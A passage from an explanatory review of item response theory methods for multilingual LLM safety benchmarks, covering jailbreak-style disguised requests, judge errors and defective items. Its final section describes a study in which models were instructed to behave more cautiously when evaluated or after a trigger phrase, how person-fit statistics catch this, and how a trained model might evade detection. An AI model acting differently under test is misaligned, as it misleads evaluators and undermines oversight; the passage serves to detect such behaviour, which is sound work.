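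Sampling noise is a much smaller problem. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.90.

### One trait across harm categories

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one trait, based on a factor analysis of 18 categories of harm, such as theft and self-harm. On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, which indicates a dominant factor. On XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which is borderline because common rules of thumb set the minimum between 3 and 5.

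They also calculated Yen's Q3 for pairs of requests. The average was 0.027 within harm categories and 0.004 between them. The small difference suggests that responses to requests about the same kind of harm have little correlation beyond what θ explains. This comparison does not cover dependence between translations of the same request. A model that is unusually likely to refuse requests about car theft may refuse the hot-wire question in all ten languages, and the equation has no term for this.

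The one-factor result differs from the two or three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across eight benchmarks, largely because the prompts differ. MultiJail contains requests meant to be harmful, and one judge scores them all for refusal. It has no tests of truthfulness or over-refusal, so it cannot reveal factors that depend on them. Its single factor is probably the one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness.

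Stewart and colleagues found more than one dimension within HarmBench alone, which is harder to reconcile. Most of the improvement from their extra dimensions came from copyright items, a category that MultiJail lacks. They also found a smaller difference between direct requests and those embedded in a scenario, which MultiJail's short questions would not show. Finally, they modeled individual responses, while Zhang and colleagues averaged by category, which hides any differences within a category.

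Another limitation is the small number of distinct models. Since configurations of the same base model are nearly identical, Zhang and colleagues effectively analyzed 18 categories with 16 respondents, too few to detect minor factors. Small samples can also make a common factor hard to confirm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of agent safety and general capability. The first component explained 41% of the variance in a rank-based analysis, but parallel analysis retained no factor.

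*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for a shared trait. Researchers pruned the part of three models that they had linked to harmful output, then tested the models on harmful requests in the same ten languages, combined with an English jailbreak instruction. Harmful responses fell by more than 99%. This suggests that different kinds of harmful answer share a mechanism inside a model. But factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, and models that all have such a mechanism can still differ in which requests activate it.

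In any case, Zhang and colleagues do not really use a one-trait model. Each configuration has a separate δ for every language besides English, so it has ten robustness values in all. The standard deviation across configurations is 0.70 for θ and 0.38 for δ. If the two are independent, robustness in English and in another language correlates at

0.70 / √(0.70² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.88.

That is high, but low enough for models to rank differently in different languages. The single trait in this study therefore applies across kinds of harm, but the reversal in English shows that it does not extend fully across languages.

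### Predicting responses the model has not seen

Zhang and colleagues scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response receives a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every safe response above every unsafe one scores 1. They compared their model with simple lookups, such as the average rate of safe responses to each request in each language.

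| Held-out data | Full IRT model | IRT model without τ | Best simple lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The first row is the best evidence that τ captures something real, since including it raises the score by 0.05. For a new language, τ cannot help because nobody has estimated it yet. The advantage over lookups in the new-language row is also less impressive than it looks, because none of the lookups used the obvious predictor, a request's average safe rate in the other nine languages.

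For a new model family, looking up each request's safe rate in that language predicts better than the full model, because θ and δ are unknown for models that have not answered anything. An evaluator could fix this by first collecting a few responses from the new models, but the test did not include that step.

### Translated tests that need no safety judge

Large shifts after translation also occur in capability benchmarks. In November 2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reported a DIF analysis of two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 knowledge questions in seven languages). The researchers tested just over 100 open models on each benchmark, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

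They fitted a Rasch model to each language separately and used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. They then tested whether each remaining question differed in difficulty from its English version, correcting for the number of tests. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions differed. The average shift across all tested questions was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. For comparison, the average size of τ in the nine translated languages of MultiJail is 0.65, or very roughly 1.8 logits at the average discrimination.

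The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded the most stable questions before testing. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors has DIF, the figure for the whole benchmark is about 36%. The MMLU average also depends heavily on Swahili, where 69% of questions showed DIF. The average for the other five languages was 24%.

Even so, these results weaken the case for reading τ as a safety gap. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, and solving it involves no refusal training and no judge of harmfulness. If translation alone can shift the difficulty of so many problems by a logit or more, similar shifts in the difficulty of harmful requests may have nothing to do with safety training.

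The evidence for the cultural explanation is also mixed. On MMLU, difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages for science than for other subjects, as one would expect if culture matters. But the share of questions with DIF was lowest in the humanities (23.5%) and highest in STEM subjects (45.1%). *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes a decomposition that identifies culture-specific questions in translated knowledge tests, which could help separate the two causes.

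Discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. On MGSM, discrimination estimates from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.61 within a language, but estimates from different languages correlated at only about 0.10. Zhang and colleagues give each request the same discrimination in all ten languages. If discrimination varies across languages as much for attacks as it does for mathematics problems, part of what they report as τ or δ is a difference in discrimination, and the size of that part will depend on how robust the tested models are.

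## Whether a flagged attack is an artifact or measures a second trait

DIF analysis can show that an attack works better on one developer's models than on equally robust models from another, but not why. The attack may exploit a gap in one developer's safety training, or the judge may misread the way that developer's models phrase a refusal. Examiners face the same problem when equally able groups perform differently on an exam question, and they usually explain the difference by saying that the question also measures a second trait.

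### DIF as a second trait

The psychometrician Terry Ackerman set out this explanation in 1992, and Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, develop it further. Suppose a test is meant to measure θ₁, but one item also draws on θ₂:

log-odds of a safe response = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d.

The item shows DIF only if a₂ is not zero and models with the same θ₁ tend to differ in θ₂ between groups. For example, suppose θ₁ is the tendency to refuse plain harmful requests and θ₂ is the ability to recognize a harmful request inside a story. A story attack has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.8 and d = 0. Among models with θ₁ = 1, developer X's have θ₂ = 1 and developer Y's have θ₂ = 0. X's models then respond safely 86% of the time and Y's 73%, a gap of 0.8 logits that comes entirely from the difference in θ₂.

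The comparison is between models with the same θ₁, so its result can differ from a comparison of group averages. Suppose both traits have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5 within each developer's models. Both developers' models average 0 on θ₂, but X's average 1 on θ₁ and Y's average 0. A model from Y with θ₁ = 1 is above average for Y, so its expected θ₂ is 0.5. A model from X with θ₁ = 1 is average for X, so its expected θ₂ is 0. At the same θ₁, the story attack therefore favors Y's models by about 0.4 logits, even though the two developers' models are equally good at recognizing stories on average.

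The trait used for matching also affects which items show DIF. Ackerman and Ma describe a simulated 30-item test of two traits. The first item measured only the first trait, the last measured only the second, and the mix changed gradually in between. One group was two standard deviations stronger on the first trait, and the other group was stronger on the second by the same amount.

| Respondents matched on | Items consistently flagged |
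|---|---|
| Total score | 1–9 and 22–30 |
| First trait | 9–30 |
| Second trait | 1–23 |
| Both traits | None |

An evaluator who matches models on their responses to plain requests could therefore flag disguised requests, and vice versa. Matching on the total score flagged the items that most purely measured one trait and did not flag those that measured both.

Whether the second trait belongs in the test depends on the test's purpose. Most evaluators would count recognizing a story as part of robustness, because attackers use stories, but would not count a habit of phrasing refusals in a way the judge understands. Both enter the equation as a₂θ₂. Shealy and Stout (1993) distinguish DIF from bias in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*, which used a multidimensional model to develop SIBTEST, the method that can test several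 items together. They call a test biased if it also measures something it was not designed to measure and the groups differ on it, so statistics cannot establish bias without knowledge of what the designer intended to measure.

Some DIF doesn't involve a second trait. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine a questionnaire that measures height and includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height, because each compares their height with that of their own sex. The item shows DIF but measures only height, relative to one's own sex. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such an item can improve a test if the analyst models the comparison correctly. A judge that rated each answer against the usual answers of the same model family would create the same kind of DIF.

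In another simulation by Ackerman and Ma, the two groups had identical distributions of both traits, but on four items only one group could use strength on one trait to make up for weakness on the other. DIF tests flagged three of these four items in 65% to 85% of runs. Language models could differ in this way if one developer relies on a separate filter and another on trained refusals.

### What reviewers find in flagged items

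In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) looked for the causes of DIF in 42,180 English and mathematics items written for US state school tests. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text for eight pairs of groups, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variance in DIF, and were most accurate for the comparison of girls and boys. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with items that favored girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" were associated with items that favored boys.

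Many of these words belong to topics that the tests were supposed to cover. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may be better writers than boys with the same total score. If so, those boys must do better on the other items, but DIF analysis flags only the writing items because there are fewer of them. In a safety test with 90 plain requests and 10 stories, it could flag the stories for the same reason.

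But the item writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, and only 6% of items showed moderate or larger DIF between girls and boys. Collections of jailbreaks get no such screening, so a larger share of their DIF may come from defects. The words also only correlate with DIF, so deleting "summarize" from an item might not change its DIF.

Experts often cannot explain DIF by reading the items. Item writers at a large testing company found four standardized test questions particularly hard to explain, and Ackerman and Ma reprint them as a challenge. A question on the Cuban missile crisis favored men, one on a chromosome disorder favored Black examinees, and one on tree growth had no DIF. Only the fourth, on tire pressure, has a possible explanation, which is that men on average know more about cars.

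Reviewers have had more success with AI benchmarks, which their creators rarely revise after release. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for defective items using correlations rather than DIF. It assumes that the total score captures everything the responses reveal about a model's ability, which implies a Rasch model. Under a Rasch model, items correlate only through θ, and a higher θ raises the chance of success on every item, so no two items should correlate negatively. An item that correlates negatively with the others breaks these assumptions and may be defective.

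They applied this to nine benchmarks and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where flagging was most accurate, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had substantive flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 invalid items that an earlier revision had missed. Correcting such faults can change rankings, as when the earlier revision moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second.

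The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how many flawed items a random sample would contain. The earlier revision of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed, so 50 random items would include four or five. But when Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, about 30 of the 100 items they inspected were invalid, 28 of them because of grading faults. In one case the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The 84% also doesn't measure how many defective items the method missed, and on GSM8K no single statistic found them all.

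Detection improved with the number and variety of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. AIR-Bench, the only safety benchmark of the nine, had 41 models.

### Five suspicious attacks

The following table lists five situations in which the responses to an attack have more than one plausible explanation.

| Case | Pattern in the responses | Rival reading | Evidence that would decide |
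|---|---|---|---|
| An attack is hard for all models | High b, no DIF | The judge marks nearly every answer unsafe | People score the same responses |
| Only capable models can decode a disguise | Stronger models fail more, so a is negative | The prompt is garbled or the scoring is wrong | Harmless requests in the same disguise show which models can decode it |
| One developer has patched a published attack | DIF in favor of that developer | Its models resist the whole class of attack | Unpublished attacks of the same kind |
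| The prompt is harmless | High b, and the strictest models do best | The request is harmful and most models handle it badly | Raters judge the request without seeing any responses |
| The judge misreads one family's style | DIF against that family, or a lower θ for it | The family is less robust | People score responses without knowing the family |

Suppose models with θ = 0 are labeled safe on an attack only about 5% of the time. The attack may be hard to resist, with a difficulty of b = 3. Or it may be easy to resist, with b = −2, but the judge wrongly marks 95% of safe responses as unsafe. Both explanations predict that these models will be labeled safe 4% to 5% of the time. Their predictions differ for a model with θ = 6, which would be labeled safe 95% of the time under the first and 5% under the second, but the evaluator may not have such a model. Reading 20 of the responses would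 settle the question sooner.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items because they were unanswered or gave the same result for every model. Some may be attacks that work on every model, and others may be broken, so an evaluator should read them before discarding them.

When an attack disguises a request so that the model must decode it, the probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model decodes the request multiplied by the probability that it complies after decoding it.

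| Models | Decode the request | Comply if decoded | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 92% |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Strong | 95% | 50% | 53% |
| Strongest | 99% | 10% | 90% |

Among models that decode the request, stronger ones comply less often. Yet the overall safe rate falls from weak to strong models and recovers only for the strongest. If stronger models are also more robust on the rest of the test, a pool without the strongest group will give the item a negative discrimination. With all four groups, the curve falls and then rises, which no standard item response model can represent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a prior for their two-parameter models that allows only positive discriminations, so such an item would look uninformative and their short tests would probably leave it out.

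One AIR-Bench prompt uses imitation slang to ask for a graphic novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood it and wrote about a woman. Truong and colleagues' screen would flag this item, and reviewers would then have to decide whether it is an artifact or measures a second trait. Truong and colleagues classify it as ambiguous and therefore invalid. An evaluator who studies how slang can disguise a request could keep it, because the models that understood the request may have produced the stereotype it asked for.

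When an attack has been patched, the evaluator needs to know how far the protection extends. Suppose a published attack has become 3 logits easier for X's models to resist. If the advantage falls to 0.4 logits on new wordings of the attack and to zero on other attacks of the same kind, X's models have mostly learned to recognize the published text. If it is still 2.5 logits on attacks written after their training ended, they have learned something more general. The item is sound in both cases, because the attack does rarely work on X's models. The effect on θ can be small. If all 200 items in a test had a difficulty of 0 and 20 of them were patched this way, the estimate for a model with θ = 0 would rise by about 0.18 logits.

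A harmless prompt in the attack set is hard to catch. Models seem to differ mainly in strictness, their general tendency to refuse, so those that refuse harmful requests most often also tend to refuse harmless ones. The harmless prompt would therefore look like a difficult attack with good discrimination. A screen for negative correlations would not flag it, and an adaptive test might select it more often.

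In a clear example from AIR-Bench, a prompt asks how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts digitally, and the benchmark classifies it as negative stereotyping. Truong and colleagues report that the grading marked any answer that mentioned consulting a professional as correct, whatever else it contained.

In the earlier example, the judge wrongly flagged 2% of one model's safe responses and 15% of another's, which produced a gap of 0.87 logits between their measured safe rates even though the models were equally safe. If the judge's error rates for two model families differ like this under only one disguise, that disguise shows DIF, but if they differ on every item, the family with more wrong flags gets a lower θ and no item shows DIF. To check whether style is responsible, an evaluator can have that family's responses rewritten in the other family's style, with the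 content unchanged, and run the judge again.

### Why the responses alone cannot settle it

These cases have a common limit, which follows from how item response models use the data.

1. The software sees only safe and unsafe labels. If two explanations give every cell of the table the same probability, no amount of data of this kind can separate them.
2. A defect that makes every item equally harder for one family looks like low robustness in that family, because the zero point of each family's scale is arbitrary.
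3. Making one item a logit harder for every family has the same effect whether the cause is a clever disguise or a faulty prompt. A defect that affects all families equally therefore looks like difficulty.
4. DIF is what remains after the analyst has accounted for overall robustness and overall difficulty. Both a defect and a relevant second trait can produce it.

Whether an item shows DIF therefore does not settle whether it is defective. For example, if a judge treated every long answer as harmful, the error would not show up as DIF if all model families wrote equally long answers.

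Points 2 and 3 hold exactly only if a defect shifts the log-odds by a constant, and real defects often affect the data in other ways. A judge that wrongly flags 15% of safe responses caps a model's measured safe rate at 85%, even on very easy items. A model that was one logit less robust would still approach 100% on those items, so an evaluator with enough of them could see the difference. But a model that complied with 15% of requests at random would have the same 85% ceiling, so somebody still has to read the responses to tell whether the judge or the model is at fault.

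### Evidence from outside the response table

In 2004, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Many other definitions of validity depend instead on whether the scores correlate with other measures as theory predicts, or whether people have good grounds for how they interpret the scores. The causal definition suits attacks well because evaluators can copy a language model, change one thing in its training and test both versions, which examiners cannot do with pupils.

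Testing predictions takes less work, so it can come first. An evaluator could estimate θ from plain requests and stories, then use it to predict how models respond to invented codes and long conversations. The evaluator would also need to estimate the difficulties of the new attacks from a few models before predicting the responses of the rest. If θ measures a general trait, the models that were most robust to the old attacks should also do best on the new ones. Predicting randomly held-out responses is a weaker test, because the fit already uses other responses to the same attacks. Even a successful prediction would not show what the trait is, since a model that refuses everything would also be safe against the new attacks.

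Human scoring tests the judge directly. The scorers should not know which family wrote a response or which items the analysis flagged. They should also score a sample of unflagged items, because otherwise the evaluator will find errors only among the flagged items and can't estimate how many the analysis missed. A language model can do a first pass. When OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K items for Truong and colleagues, 98% of the items it called invalid were invalid.

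If the evaluator suspects a faulty prompt, they can repair it and test the same models again. They should also retest some flagged items unchanged, because flagged items have extreme estimates partly by chance, and their DIF will usually shrink on a second measurement even without a repair. Any new wording can also change an item's difficulty, so they should reword and retest some sound items too. If DIF falls from 2 logits to 0.3 on the repaired items and only to 1.7 on the unchanged ones, the fault probably caused most of the original DIF.

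Training is the most direct test of whether θ is a cause. Suppose a developer trains copies of several models to refuse harmful requests hidden in stories, and the log-odds of a safe response to such stories rise by 1.5. The table shows what else should change under each of three explanations.

| What training changed | Story attacks | Other attacks | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
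| Discernment | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Strictness | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Resistance to stories only | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A real intervention would probably produce a mixture of these. The developer needs the harmless requests to tell greater strictness from better discernment. The developer should also use several separately pretrained models, as in any study of a training method.

These experiments would test specific causal claims, but the evaluator would still have to decide which traits the evaluation should measure. If training shows that recognizing stories is a separate trait, the evaluator could include it in θ, report it separately or leave it out.

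### Models that behave differently under test

All of this assumes that the responses reflect how the model normally behaves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied responses that don't, using a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers call the resulting behavior *sandbagging*, a term that more often refers to hiding a capability. Some models received the instruction for every item, some only for the category of harm in which they were weakest, and some only for prompts that contained a trigger phrase.

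To detect this, the researchers used a *person-fit statistic*, which measures how improbable a respondent's responses are given its estimated θ. Suppose a model with θ = 0 answers four items with b = −2 and four with b = 2. If it handles all the easy items safely and fails all the hard ones, the Rasch probability of that pattern is 36%. If it does the reverse, the total score is the same, but the probability is about one in 25 million. The statistic, called l_z, takes the logarithm of this probability, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. Here l_z is 1.0 for the first pattern and −7.7 for the second.

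The researchers flagged any run whose l_z fell among the lowest tenth of values from 171 genuine models, which fixes the false-positive rate at 10%. They used 196 HarmBench items and three versions of the instruction, with 10 or 11 runs for each combination.

| When the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person fit |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category only | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase only | 97% |
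| On every item | 35% |

Selective caution produces an odd pattern because the model does much better on some items than its other responses would predict. Uniform caution mostly makes a model look more robust, so its pattern fits the curves well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added a comparison with the model's earlier θ, using 40 items. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. Flagging a model that fails either test also causes more false alarms, and the comparison requires an earlier estimate from when the model behaved normally, because a model that had been extra cautious in every previous test would show no change.

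They also compared individual responses with stored ones to check whether an online service was still running the same model. With 500 items, this method identified 13 of 14 distinct models, even though some models have nearly the same θ.

If one model in a hundred sandbagged selectively, a test that caught 93% of such cases with a 10% false-positive rate would be right about only one flagged model in about twelve. The tested models were following system-prompt instructions to sandbag and did not try to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to a model trained to evade these tests. Such a model could imitate the response pattern of a slightly more robust model, which would fit the curves and change θ too little to notice.

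Person fit has the same ambiguity as DIF. If a developer has patched a few dozen difficult attacks, its model will resist those attacks and still fail easier ones. That pattern could give the model a low l_z even if the model doesn't change its behavior when tested, and the auditor would need to try new attacks and read the responses to find out why.
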